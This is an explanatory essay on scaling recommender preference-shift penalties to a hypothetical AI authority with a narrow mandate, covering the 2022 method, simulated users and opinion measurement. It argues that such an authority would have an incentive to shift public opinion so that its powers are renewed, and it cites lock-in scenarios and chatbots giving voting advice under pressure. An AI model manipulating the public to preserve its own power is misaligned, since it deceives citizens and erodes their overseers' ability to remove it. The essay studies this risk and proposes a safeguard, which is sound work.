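# Can penalties on AI-induced preference shifts be scaled from individual users to societies?

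## What is a preference-shift penalty, and why consider one for a whole society?

A recommender system is the software that chooses which videos, posts or products a person sees next on a site like YouTube or Amazon. Companies usually train it to maximise engagement, such as clicks, purchases or minutes watched. Over an afternoon, that more or less means giving people what they like. Over months, the system can also raise engagement by changing what people like, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. A site may have a few hundred good videos on chess openings but an endless supply of celebrity gossip, so a user who drifts from chess to gossip will probably watch more. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) add that strong tastes can bring in more engagement than lukewarm ones. They conclude that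 training on long-run engagement creates an incentive to move users towards whatever is easiest to serve. The incentive exists even if no engineer intends it, because shifting tastes this way raises the engagement score.

A preference-shift penalty is a term in the training score that makes such changes costly. In its plainest form:

score = engagement − λ × distance from the baseline

The baseline is the course of preferences that the designers compare with the actual course, and λ (lambda) is a weight they choose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one way of running the feed serves the chess player's present tastes and produces 10 points of engagement. Another turns her towards gossip over a few weeks and produces 14, but leaves her preferences 8 units from the baseline. Without a penalty, the second way wins, 14 to 10. With a weight of 1, it scores 14 − 8 = 6 and loses. With a weight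 of 0.25, it scores 14 − 2 = 12 and wins again. It also wins with a weight of 1 if the designers measure the shift as 3 units when it is really 8, because 14 − 3 = 11. The penalty works only if the designers' estimate of the distance is roughly right, and making that estimate is most of the difficulty.

Machine-learning researchers call each "way of running the feed" a policy, meaning a rule that determines what the system does next based on what it has observed so far. The term does not refer to government policy here.

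The natural shift is the change in a user's preferences that would have happened without the system's influence, and the induced shift is the change the system caused. Only the induced shift should be penalized. The user's tastes on the day she signed up would therefore be a poor baseline, since the penalty would count every later change against the system, including those that come with growing older. But the natural shift is a counterfactual that nobody can observe directly, because a chess player who used the recommender can't also be observed without it. Carroll and colleagues approximate it by estimating how a user's preferences would have moved had she seen random items, and they tested the resulting penalty on simulated users.

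The usual way to estimate a counterfactual with real people is a randomised experiment, which assigns the treatment by lottery. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes one run by the AI Security Institute, a UK government body. The institute recruited 2,858 people, recorded their beliefs about immigration, climate change, criminal justice reform and vaccines, and had them research two of the four topics with either a chatbot or a search engine. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), the paper on this research, reports that people were assigned to the chatbot or the search engine at random, and that both increased political knowledge equally well. Because the assignment was random, the two groups were alike on average at the start, so the search-engine group's results could be used to estimate what the chatbot users would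 have learnt without a chatbot.

### An AI authority with a narrow mandate

A very different system is an AI authority, which here means a hypothetical AI system with lasting power to enforce some rules on a whole society. One might have the single job of enforcing a ban on biological weapons. It could inspect laboratories, track orders for certain equipment and close a facility that breaks the rules. It would have no power over taxes or schools, and a legislature would vote every few years on whether to renew its powers.

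The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early statement of the general idea in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), which wrote up informal remarks he had published in 2002. A singleton is a world order in which one decision-making agency at the top can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. It could be a world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom suggested that the machine version might be almost invisible in daily life, a "subtle enforcer of certain background conditions" such as security.

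*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) considers how long such an arrangement could last. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The paper argues that an institution run by AGI could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. One of its examples is a ban on weapons of mass destruction. The claim is about feasibility, and the paper says little about whether anyone would want such an institution.

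Both works consider an authority that, once established, could last without anybody's approval. Bostrom lists surveillance and "mind-control technologies" among the things that might make a singleton permanent. The weapons authority imagined here is weaker, because its power depends on public consent. That seems the more relevant case, since people willing to accept an AI authority at all would presumably insist on being able to dismiss it. *AGI and Lock-in* allows for this design, in which an institution could be stable against everything except the decisions of certain people. But if only those people's decisions can end the authority, their opinions are the one thing it still has an incentive to influence.

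Favourable opinion helps an authority with almost any mandate. The authority can enforce the ban on biological weapons only while it exists and keeps its powers, which the legislature must renew. Legislators who want to stay in office pay some attention to what voters think of the authority, so renewal becomes more likely as its standing improves. Enforcement also becomes easier, since a laboratory director who approves of the inspections is more likely to open the door and to report a suspicious colleague. The same argument applies to an authority that enforces fishing quotas or limits on computer chips.

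The effect can be large. Suppose the authority faces a renewal vote every four years and wins each with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Its chance of winning ten in a row, as a forty-year ban would require, is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. If better public standing raises each probability to 0.99, the chance rises to about 90%. Few improvements in laboratory inspection would help the ban as much. A system trained to maximise long-run success at its mandate would therefore score higher under policies that improve its public standing, which is all "motive" means here. This is true even though the mandate does not mention public opinion, just as the recommender could score higher by changing users' tastes even though its engagement score did not mention them.

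One objection comes from Bostrom, who thinks it a mistake to assume that a singleton must share the habits of large human bureaucracies, such as the tendency to expand their own powers. That is fair, but the argument holds as long as the authority does its task better by keeping the powers it already has. The claim covers "almost any" mandate, rather than all, because there are exceptions. An authority whose powers lapse for good on a fixed date has less to gain from being liked, and so does a system whose training counts only the next day's results (though Carroll and colleagues cite work in which even short-sighted recommenders influenced users in systematically undesirable ways). An authority can also win public favour innocently, by doing the job well and letting people see it. But a score based on the mandate alone doesn't distinguish this from manipulation, which may take less effort.

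Why a penalty, then, and not a flat prohibition on influencing the public? Mainly because the prohibition would be impossible to obey. Any recommender policy has some influence on users' preferences, as Carroll and colleagues observe, and the same surely holds for an authority that closes laboratories and publishes its reasons. What the designers can hope to limit is the amount:

score = success at the mandate − λ × distance of public opinion from the baseline

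The natural baseline is opinion in the comparison society, meaning the same society without the AI authority's influence. In the original work, Carroll and colleagues simulated an unpenalised recommender that drove users into one small region of the space of tastes, and they briefly wondered what would happen if that space were a political axis.

But the second formula replaces "preferences" with "opinion", which is a different thing. A preference ranks options, as when the chess player would rather watch an endgame than an interview. An opinion is a judgement on a public question, such as whether inspectors should be able to enter a laboratory unannounced. Evidence can bear on it, and a person may hold it for years without acting on it. A political identity is the group a person counts as her own, such as a party or a national movement, and it often brings many opinions with it. A weapons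 authority could gain support by changing any of the three. It might persuade people that inspections work, or it might make approval of inspections part of being a patriot. The second change would probably be harder to undo.

### Where things stand in late 2026

No AI authority exists, but people do ask AI systems about politics, and estimates of how many do so vary a good deal. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports a survey of 5,273 American adults in October, just before the midterm elections. About half use chatbots, but only 8% said they were using them for information about those elections. Of that 8%, 40% wanted suggestions on how to vote, or about 3% of all adults. Yet AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* (2026) cites a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship in which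 two in five Americans said they had used AI tools to search for election information. The wording may explain some of the gap, since "AI tools" can include the summaries at the top of a search page and "had used" covers a longer period than "are using".

British figures lie in between. In a 2026 survey of 2,137 UK adults, *How AI is shaping elections* (Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen, 2026) found that 20.3% used chatbots for political information, compared with 9% in a different sample two years earlier. It also found that 4.5% had used AI to help decide a vote. The sample may overrepresent AI users, as 93.1% had tried a chatbot. Before the 2026 Scottish election, *From chatbots to the ballotbox* (Luxton, Frelin and colleagues, 2026) found that 71% never used chatbots for election purposes, while 7% had used one to help choose whom to vote for, rising to 13% among those aged 16 to 24. Figures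 for news are similar. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people globally use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year before, and 1% call AI their main source.

Most political use of chatbots looks mundane. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, searched 4.3 million publicly available chatbot conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.9% of them, mostly requests for information or for help with drafting and documents. The collection is not a representative sample of users, so the percentage is weak evidence about the public at large, but it is plausible that most political requests are practical.

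Chatbots give voting advice under light pressure. For NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), reporters posed as New York voters of differing politics and told five chatbots that they were in a hurry. All five at first declined to recommend candidates, but four produced lists after two or three prompts. Those lists matched candidates to views the supposed voter had already stated, so they are not evidence of an induced shift. Yousefi and colleagues do note experiments finding that AI can persuade people on political issues. Today's chatbots come from rival companies, enforce nothing and face no renewal vote. Still, they show that AI systems can already reach voters with political advice, and that an AI authority could do something similar without a rival to counter it.

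AI companies' safeguards mostly concern individual conversations. OpenAI's election policy, as quoted by NPR, describes ChatGPT as "designed to avoid behavior that would manipulate a user". A society-wide preference-shift penalty would instead require an estimate of how far opinion has shifted across the population and how much of that shift the system caused.

### From one user to a society

Carroll and colleagues studied users who don't interact. What the chess player sees changes only her, so the designers can estimate each user's shift separately and add up the results. Citizens, however, talk to each other. In the classic two-step account of political communication, which Zu cites, opinion leaders pass ideas from the mass media to the wider public. Similarly, a person who has never talked to an AI authority could pick up its view of the world from a brother-in-law who has. Adding up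 separate estimates misses these spillovers, in which what the system does to one person affects another.

A company can also show random items to a few thousand users and its ordinary feed to everyone else, but a weapons ban applies to the whole country at once. No other country has the same history and quarrels but no authority, and neighbouring states differ in too many other ways to serve as an undisputed comparison. The comparison society has to come from a model or a partial substitute, and the authority's score depends on how good that model or substitute is.

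Even with perfect measurements, average opinion can hide opposite shifts among groups within a country. If half the citizens move five points towards the authority and the other half five points away, the average stays the same but the country is more divided. Something similar may already be happening on a small scale. In the survey by Yousefi and colleagues, 10.1% of the people who had asked AI about a politician said the answers made them less favourable, and 9.6% said more favourable. These shifts nearly cancel, though about a fifth of these people reported a change of mind. Yousefi and colleagues advise caution with such self-reports. Whoever designs the penalty has to decide whether opposite shifts offset each other, and whether a shift in a small minority counts as much as the same shift in the majority.

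Politics is also slow. The simulated users made ten choices each, which a real recommender can collect from a person in an evening. But trust in a public institution grows or erodes over years, elections are years apart, and children who grow up under the authority will never have known anything else. By the time an induced shift is large enough to measure reliably, voters may already have acted on it and the legislature may have renewed the authority's powers.

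## How does the penalty work for individual users, and what did its test show?

Server logs record what a recommender showed a user and what she clicked, but not what she wanted. Carroll and colleagues therefore had to infer users' preferences from their clicks, then predict how a new recommender would change those preferences, before they could penalize the change. They tested this method on simulated users in 2022 and called it only a first step, but they described it in enough detail to show which parts a version for a whole society would have to replace.

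### From clicks to preferences

The method describes a user's preferences at any moment as a list of numbers, or vector, and describes each item with a vector of the same length. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results gives the item's value to the user. Suppose the entries stand for chess and gossip, and the chess player has preferences (0.8, 0.6). A pure chess video, (1, 0), is worth 0.8 to her, and a pure gossip video, (0, 1), is worth 0.6. Carroll and colleagues use this value to measure engagement. Shifting a user's tastes means turning her vector towards other items.

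A user's preferences are part of a larger "internal state", which also includes everything else that affects her later behaviour, such as what she expects tomorrow's feed to contain. The method never describes this state directly.

To get from clicks to preferences, the designers need a choice model, meaning an assumed rule that links what people prefer to what they choose. Carroll and colleagues use a common one, the conditional logit. The list of items on offer at one moment is a slate, and the probability that a user picks a given item from it is proportional to

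(how common the item is in the slate) × exp(β × the item's value to her)

where β sets how consistently she follows her preferences. With β = 0 she ignores them, and with a very large β she nearly always takes the best item. If the slate holds one chess video and one gossip video, the chess player picks chess 55% of the time with β = 1 and 69% of the time with β = 4. A designer who saw 69% and wrongly assumed β = 1 would conclude that she values the chess video 0.8 more than the gossip video, when the true gap is 0.2.

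The designers then train a neural network on the log. At each point in a user's history, the network takes the slates and clicks so far and outputs a probability distribution over the user's current preferences. The choice model converts this distribution into a probability of clicking each item in the next slate, and training adjusts the network until the items users clicked get high probabilities. Because the training data include clicks but not true preferences, interpreting the network's output as preferences depends on the assumed choice model.

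Carroll and colleagues consider this assumption nearly unavoidable, because designers who knew neither how preferences change nor how people act on them could hardly infer both from clicks. Even with the choice model fixed, different beliefs about a user's preferences can predict exactly the same clicks. They acknowledge this ambiguity and report that it caused no problems in their experiments, where preferences had a very simple form.

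Once trained, the network can replace the user in a simulation. The designers start with the chess player's real history and draw a slate from the recommender they might deploy. They use the network and the choice model to draw a plausible click, add the slate and click to her history, and repeat the process. They average the results of many runs to estimate her future preferences under a system she has never used.

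This kind of forecast starts from a user's present tastes, so if last year's recommender has already turned the chess player into a gossip reader, the simulation treats that change as part of her starting point. Carroll and colleagues therefore train a further network to infer the preferences she probably started with from her later clicks, and another to predict how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender. Computing the penalty requires both networks, because every training step uses an estimate of what the same user's preferences would be by now if she had seen random items from the beginning. These counterfactual estimates were somewhat less accurate than the ordinary forecasts, partly because the first network recovers only her initial preferences and loses the rest of her internal state.

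### Two baselines and a distance

Carroll and colleagues pick out some changes of preference they are prepared to trust, which they call "safe shifts", and treat large departures from these as suspect. They don't try to define good and bad changes. The approach is deliberately cautious, and they accept that it will sometimes penalise a harmless recommender.

The paper uses two baselines. The first is the user's initial preferences, held fixed, which the paper calls "very crude". The second is the natural shift, which would ideally be the path of a user who could take in all the content in existence and fully controlled how her own preferences developed. No such user exists to provide data, so the paper uses random items instead. This removes the system's selection, but the user still sees only what the site stocks. If nine-tenths of a site's content is gossip, about nine-tenths of a random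 feed will be too, and the "natural" shift will include the gossip's effects.

The distance from a baseline compares two values of the same clicked item:

distance = total over all steps of (value of the chosen item under her actual preferences − value of that item under her baseline preferences)

If the chess player clicks a gossip video that she now values at 0.9 but would have valued at 0.3 without the recommender's influence, that click adds 0.6 to the penalty. The recommender is thus penalized when people like its recommendations but would not have liked them had it left them alone.

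The training objective subtracts both distances from engagement. Write E for engagement under the user's actual preferences, I for the value of the same clicks under her initial preferences, and N for their value under her natural ones. With weights a and b on the two distances,

score = E − a(E − I) − b(E − N) = (1 − a − b)E + aI + bN

The pseudocode in an appendix has a plus sign in front of the distance, which must be a slip, since it would reward the system for shifting people. In the test, Carroll and colleagues weighted E, I and N equally (a = b = 1/3). The penalised recommender therefore has to satisfy the user as she is now, as she was at the start and as she would have become with a random feed.

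The formula also limits how strict the designers can be, so raising the penalty doesn't simply trade engagement for safety. With a single baseline and a weight of 1, E cancels out, and the recommender serves only the preferences the user would have had. Above 1, E has a negative weight, so the system would score higher by showing the actual user things she doesn't like.

### The test on simulated users

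Checking an estimate of someone's preferences requires knowing their true preferences, which no real user can provide. Carroll and colleagues therefore wrote rules for artificial users and withheld them from the network. Both the users' preferences and the items are directions on a circle. An item is worth 1 to a user if it points the same way as her preferences, 0 if it is at a right angle to them, and −1 if it points the opposite way.

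All the users' preferences start near 130 degrees. Users choose most consistently when their preferences are around 270 degrees, where β reaches 4, and there is a smaller peak of 1 around 80 degrees. The recommender gains more from consistent users because they more often click what they value most. Users tend to adopt preferences that would make the feed they expect more rewarding, and they expect future feeds to resemble the most common items in the latest one. A recommender that keeps showing items near 270 degrees can therefore lead them to like those items. With random feeds, most of them drift towards 80 degrees instead. They can't refuse a whole slate or close the app.

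The log contained 10,000 histories of ten steps each. The network was trained on 7,500 of them and checked on the rest. On the held-out histories, its estimates were almost as good as those from an exact calculation that used the users' true rules. The estimates remained good when Carroll and colleagues gave the network a moderately wrong choice model, but a larger error made them worse. A wrong choice model also tended to make the network predict clicks less accurately, which designers could observe with real users.

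Carroll and colleagues then trained several recommenders and scored each on the users' true preferences. Subtracting their figures gives the distances in the last two columns.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural preferences | Sum | Distance from initial | Distance from natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 | 3.72 | 3.70 |
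| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 | 7.57 | 8.58 |
| Long-horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 | −0.93 | 0.71 |
| Long-horizon, penalty, trained on the learned user model | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 | −0.13 | 1.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender gets the most engagement, but by their initial preferences, users would have valued the items they click at slightly below zero. With the penalty, both distances almost disappear, but engagement falls from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%, which puts it below even the short-sighted recommender's. Carroll and colleagues describe this drop as slight, though a company would surely disagree.

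The sum is also weak evidence about whether users are better off. The penalised recommenders were trained to maximise it, so a high sum shows that the training worked. Better evidence comes from a plot of the users' true preferences, which stay visibly closer to the two baselines under the penalty. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded. That is reasonable for testing a remedy, but it doesn't show how much real recommenders manipulate users.

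One figure in the table, −0.93, is negative because the formula gives a signed gap rather than an ordinary distance. Here it means that the items users clicked suited their initial preferences better than their actual ones. A negative gap raises the score, so the penalty becomes a small bonus. The gap can also be zero after a large shift. If a recommender shifts a user's preferences from 130 degrees to 70 and she clicks an item at 100, the item is 30 degrees from both her old and her new preferences. Its value is 0.87 either way, so the gap is zero. Gaps from different steps can also cancel out. Carroll and colleagues note that designers could easily substitute another measure, and for political opinion they would probably have to.

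The table's last row is the closest to practice, because a company would not want to train an unfinished recommender on live users and would use the learned user model instead. The recommender that Carroll and colleagues trained this way scored 15.52 on the users' true preferences, nearly as high as the 16.05 scored by the one trained directly on the artificial users.

The learned model was less reliable for measurement. For the long-horizon recommender without a penalty, which did the most damage, the model's figures imply distances of 4.30 from the initial preferences and 3.53 from the natural ones. The true distances were 7.57 and 8.58. This error is close to the hypothetical one in the previous section, where designers measured a shift of 8 as 3. It did little harm here, because the model also underestimated engagement and the penalised recommender still came out far ahead. But in a closer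 comparison, the model scored the penalised recommender trained on the model itself above the one trained on the artificial users, 15.15 to 14.87, when the true order was the reverse. The difference is small, but it is in the direction one would expect when designers use the same model for training and evaluation.

### What the method relies on

Carroll and colleagues also tested their predictions across a whole population. They ran 1,000 simulated users through a random recommender and averaged the predicted preferences at each step. The average closely resembled the true one. But they simulated each user alone, and no user's clicks entered another user's history, so the test doesn't cover a society in which users influence one another.

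The method as a whole needs the following:

- Many users who don't affect one another. The network learns how preferences change by comparing thousands of separate histories. A country supplies millions of citizens but only one history of them together.
- Varied past recommenders. To predict how people would react to a new system, the network needs examples of people reacting to feeds somewhat like the new one. Carroll and colleagues hope that companies have such data, since they change their systems often.
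- A random recommender that somebody could actually run. In the test, half of the log came from a system that showed an even mix of all content 80% of the time, so the network had seen something very close to the baseline it was to estimate.
- A known choice model. Designers could drop it by penalising changes in behaviour instead, but they would then no longer be measuring preferences.
- A short horizon. Each simulated click becomes an input for the next, so an early error affects everything after it. Ten steps leave little room for errors to build up.

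Carroll and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They add that real people's preferences depend on their beliefs about the world as well as on what they expect to find in a feed, so the method might need much more data, and more varied data. This matters more for politics than for videos. For example, a voter's view of laboratory inspections depends on whether she thinks anyone is making weapons, and the artificial users have no beliefs of that kind.

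### Experiments on real users

No trial of the penalty on real users seems to have appeared by October 2026, but companies have run experiments on related questions. In 2021, a year before the penalty, Facebook described a model in which users drift slightly towards recommendations they already like. In this model, even a mild drift led to feeds that concentrated more and more on one category without outside intervention. The company also experimented with ranking borderline nudity lower on a large video recommender for users who had consistently seen a lot of it. Exposure fell, and overall engagement rose by 2%.

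That result contrasts with the 30% loss in the simulation and shows that restraint doesn't always reduce engagement. But the engineers had chosen one kind of content in advance and demoted it, whereas a preference-shift penalty has to detect unwanted change without being told which content to target. The reported result also covers only exposure and engagement, so it doesn't show whether anyone's tastes moved back.

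The choice model is probably the easiest assumption to check. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) reports an experiment at Netflix with eight groups of about a million users each. For five weeks, the company showed each group more of one category, such as unscripted programmes, in place of randomly selected other titles. This tested whether a statistical model had correctly captured how recommendations affect what people watch. A company could check an assumed choice rule in much the same way. But the experiment tested what people choose from a given set of recommendations, not whether five weeks of extra unscripted programmes made them want more of those programmes.

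Lasting changes in behaviour are hard to interpret. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign for a socially useful purpose. Users behaved differently during the campaign, the recommender learned from that behaviour and rearranged their feeds, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The researchers attribute the lasting effect to the recommender's adaptation, though someone who saw only the engagement figures might conclude that the campaign had changed people's tastes. Carroll and colleagues' network takes the slates as inputs, so it could in principle be used to distinguish the two explanations, provided the log records everything the user saw.

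### Simulated users since 2022

Carroll and colleagues modelled users with a small network trained on clicks. Many researchers now give a large language model a description of a person and have it browse a recommender in that person's place. The obvious way to check these simulated users is an A/B test, a randomised experiment on two versions of a live system.

*SimUSER* (2025) and *AlignUSER* (2026) each present such a simulator and compare simulated with real outcomes on a set of 55 past A/B tests, measured by the average number of pages people visited. *SimUSER* reports a higher correlation with the real results than two earlier simulators achieved. In a separate test, *AlignUSER* matched real users' next action 51% of the time, compared with 22% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

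A high correlation helps a company pick the better of two feeds, but it is less reassuring for a penalty, which subtracts the estimated size of the shift. Suppose three changes to a website really add 1, 2 and 3 pages per visit, and a simulator predicts 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The correlation is perfect, but every estimate is too small by a factor of ten, and a penalty based on these estimates would have almost no effect. The number of pages someone visits also doesn't measure her preferences.

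In *UserArena*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) take the comparison with real outcomes further. Their benchmark contains 64,729 shopping sessions by 11,010 people. It tests whether simulated shoppers reproduce the effect that a change of recommender had on real shoppers in an A/B test. None of the six other benchmarks they compare it with includes such a test. Of the simulators they tried, their own came closest to the real effect. The test covers only one pair of recommenders on one shopping site, but it is the right kind of test when the size of an effect matters. The records are also much longer than the ten steps in the 2022 work, averaging about 86 actions for each shopper with linked sessions.

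*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 human participants with 31 user simulators on tasks in which a user works with an AI agent. The simulators were too cooperative and too alike in style, and they gave more positive feedback than the humans did. The agents also succeeded more often with the simulators. These were not recommender tasks, so the findings apply only loosely to recommenders.

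Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, found a similar problem in recommender simulators, including SimUSER. Each simulated user has an activity setting, which should affect how long she browses but not what she likes. When Kim and colleagues raised it from low to high on a set of film data, SimUSER's average satisfaction score rose from 4.85 to 7.12. It still rose, from 3.89 to 6.03, when nine in ten of the films on offer came from the bottom of the recommender's ranking. In the same data, more active real users give lower ratings. Telling the simulator how well each page matched the user's past tastes partly fixed the problem. This matters for a preference-shift penalty because if a new feed gets simulated users to browse more, the simulation may also wrongly show them liking it more.

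Perhaps the most serious problem is with the comparison, which needs the same person under both recommenders. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, argue that simulations with language models often fail to keep the person the same. Suppose the prompt says only that the person is a thirty-year-old man. If a health coach talks to him in technical terms, the language model may assume he is a serious athlete, but if the coach speaks in generalities, it may assume he rarely exercises. The experimenter would then mistake differences between two men for effects of the coach.

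In a randomised experiment on real people, users who fit the same description have the same distribution of unstated characteristics under both treatments. In the simulation, that distribution depends on the treatment, although the treatment comes later and could not have changed who the person already was. Lin and colleagues detect this by asking the simulated users about things no treatment could alter, such as their race, and checking whether the answers differ between treatments. They found evidence of the problem in several major families of language models. Adding details to the description helped when the details were relevant to the treatment and the outcome, but less relevant ones sometimes made the problem worse.

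Carroll and colleagues' network doesn't fill in a written description of a person, but a related error could affect it on real data. A site might use the chess player's purchases to infer that she likes chess and fill her feed with it, while the log omits the purchases. The network's training data would then contain many people who saw chess feeds and clicked on chess, and part of the feed's apparent influence would be a taste they already had. The 2022 test could not reveal this error. Real recommenders are designed to show different things to different people, but the past recommenders in the test chose their slates at random, without regard to the user, so the log was in effect a randomised experiment.

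A recent system that trains a recommender on simulated reactions does not settle the matter either. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator built from the logs of a short-video platform, using 435,000 samples with histories of 150 steps. It predicted likes, shares and other reactions with an average accuracy of 70%, compared with 67% for the same language model without the extra training. On Amazon film reviews, its predicted ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with the real ones. The resulting recommender received a higher total reward than the other recommenders tested over ten rounds of interaction with the simulator.

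The test's ten rounds were no longer than the histories used in 2022, and the simulator generated both the users and the scores. Li and colleagues say the test measures consistency with the simulator and not real long-term satisfaction. They add that errors may compound from round to round and that they ran no test on live users. Carroll and colleagues could rescore their recommenders on their artificial users' true preferences, which revealed the errors in their learned model. A company can compare real people's predicted clicks with their actual clicks, but it can't rescore its recommender in the same way because it has no record of their true preferences.

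## What would be measured in place of a user's preferences?

Carroll and colleagues concede that preferences inferred from clicks describe behaviour at one moment and don't capture what a user wants in the long run. This limitation is tolerable for a video site, which earns money from each click. But a citizen makes few choices that bear on a weapons authority, perhaps a vote every four years and an occasional answer to a pollster, and the views that matter are those she still holds at its next renewal. The designers therefore need to choose something else to measure and find a way to observe it in people who may have reasons to hide it.

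### Five candidates

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, divide preferences into four layers, which can pull in different directions: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Clicks mostly reflect short-term wants, while politics depends more on the other layers. The main candidates are these:

| Quantity | What it shows | How fast it usually moves |
|---|---|---|
| Policy opinions | A judgement on one issue, such as unannounced inspections | Slowly, except after a scandal or an attack |
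| Approval of the authority | An overall verdict that mixes results, trust and mood | Within months |
| Party identity | Which political group a person counts as her own | Over years |
| Values | Broad priorities, such as security compared with privacy | Over decades |
| Votes | A choice between packages of policies and candidates | Only at elections |

Approval is the obvious choice, because renewal depends on it most directly. It also changes quickly. When the Levada Center, a Russian polling organisation, asked people directly whether they supported Vladimir Putin, 88% said yes in March 2015 and 63% in November 2020. The figure was still 63% in March 2021 but had reached 69% by June, according to *Is Putin's Popularity (Still) Real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2022). A measure this responsive would pick up an authority's influence early, but it would also pick up the effects of recessions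 and scandals.

Approval is also hard to compare with a baseline, because the comparison society has no authority to approve of. A model of that society could at most predict whether people would want an authority, which is different from whether they are satisfied with one that has existed for ten years. Policy opinions avoid this problem, since people can have a view on unannounced inspections whether or not an AI system carries them out. But an authority could gain approval without changing any policy opinion, for example by making people think it more competent.

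Changes in party identity or values would be more worrying, but they are slow. Kanwal and Tran cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argued that people's core values reflect the conditions of their early lives, so a society's values change as younger generations replace older ones. Changes that take a generation would not show up in time for the next renewal vote.

An advantage of measuring votes is that legislators care about them and people cast them in secret. But someone who votes for a party that backs the authority may have chosen it for its tax policy. Voting figures can also influence opinion. FREE Policy Briefs' *Do Election Results Shape Legitimacy Perceptions in Autocracy?* (2026) describes an experiment on a nationally representative sample of Russian voters, in which news of high turnout raised trust in the government and news of low turnout reduced it. The effect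 came mainly from government supporters and people who believed that elections were honest.

Survey questions have a similar problem. Kanwal and Tran cite a finding that people favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told its death rate, although the two figures carry the same information. They conclude that asking about a preference helps to form it. The designers should at least keep the wording fixed from year to year and not let the authority write the questions. A sensible measure would probably combine approval with a few policy opinions, and use identity and values as a slower check.

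### When people hide what they think

A choice model that assumes users click on what they like is plausible for videos, because nobody punishes a user for clicking on a chess video. But when a pollster asks a laboratory director what she thinks of the weapons authority, she knows that the authority can close her laboratory. Her answer depends on both her opinion and the authority's power over her, so if that power grows, the same opinion can produce a different answer. The designers can't estimate the choice model once and hold it fixed, because the system they are trying to restrain can change how opinions translate into answers.

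The economist Timur Kuran gave an influential account of such behaviour, which he calls preference falsification. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, distinguishes a person's private preference, the position she would take in a secret ballot, from her public preference, the one she conveys to others. She chooses the public preference with the highest total of

reputation (rewards and punishments for being known to hold it) + integrity (greater the closer it is to her private preference)

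The calculation leaves out the director's effect on who governs, because one person's stance makes almost no difference to that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she privately disapproves of the authority, that she values honesty 3 points more than lying, and that public approval would bring her 2 points' worth of goodwill and safety. She admits that she disapproves. If the authority then gains the power to close laboratories without appeal, and public approval becomes worth 4 points, she claims to approve even though her opinion hasn't changed.

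Kuran adds that the rewards for supporting a side grow with the number of people who support it. A widely hated government can therefore look secure, because each opponent stays quiet while the others do. In one of his examples, a fifth of the population (weighted by influence) wants change as strongly as the model allows, yet nobody supports the opposition in public. This state is stable as long as people expect it to continue. If they came to expect more than 15% to back the opposition, support would spread until everyone had joined.

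Kuran's main historical case is Iran. In September 1977, sixteen months before the monarchy ended, the CIA judged in a study that the Shah's position was very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive.

In Kuran's model, public support can collapse while private preferences stay the same. The model takes those preferences as given, however, whereas the designers of a penalty need to know whether the authority has changed them. Suppose half the citizens privately approve of the authority, and 30% of those who disapprove say that they approve. Then

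reported approval = 50% + 30% × 50% = 65%

Now suppose people become more afraid, and half of those who disapprove claim to approve. The poll rises to 75%, although nobody has changed their mind. The poll would also show about 75% if fear stayed the same and true approval rose to 64%, or if true approval fell to 40% and 58% of disapprovers lied.

Worse click predictions can alert a recommender's designers to a wrong choice model, but here all three explanations fit the poll equally well.

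A penalty on reported approval would punish intimidation, which deserves it, but it can also miss changes in true approval. Suppose the authority manipulated people into ten points of extra approval while becoming less frightening, so that the share of disapprovers who lie fell from 30% to 12.5%. True approval would rise from 50% to 60%, but the poll would stay at 65% and the penalty would register no shift. Even if the share who lie stayed at 30%, the poll would rise by only seven points, because some of the people who changed their minds were already claiming to approve.

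### An attempt to measure hidden support

Political scientists can use a "list experiment" to estimate hidden opinion without asking anyone to reveal it. *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2015) reports list experiments from two Levada surveys of about 1,600 people each. A randomly chosen group saw the names of three politicians and said how many they supported, but not which. Everyone else saw the same three names and Putin's. In January 2015, people with the short list supported 1.11 politicians on average and people with the long list 1.92. The difference, 0.81, implies that 81% supported Putin, compared with 86% who said so when asked directly. Using past Russian and Soviet leaders as the other names gave 79%. Frye and colleagues concluded that most of his support was genuine.

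Frye and colleagues also looked for ways the method could fail. A frightened person who supports nobody on the long list might answer "one", because "none" would reveal that she doesn't support Putin. In January, 37% of those who saw Putin listed with current politicians answered "one". If all of them really supported nobody, Putin's support would be only 44%, though the researchers thought this implausible.

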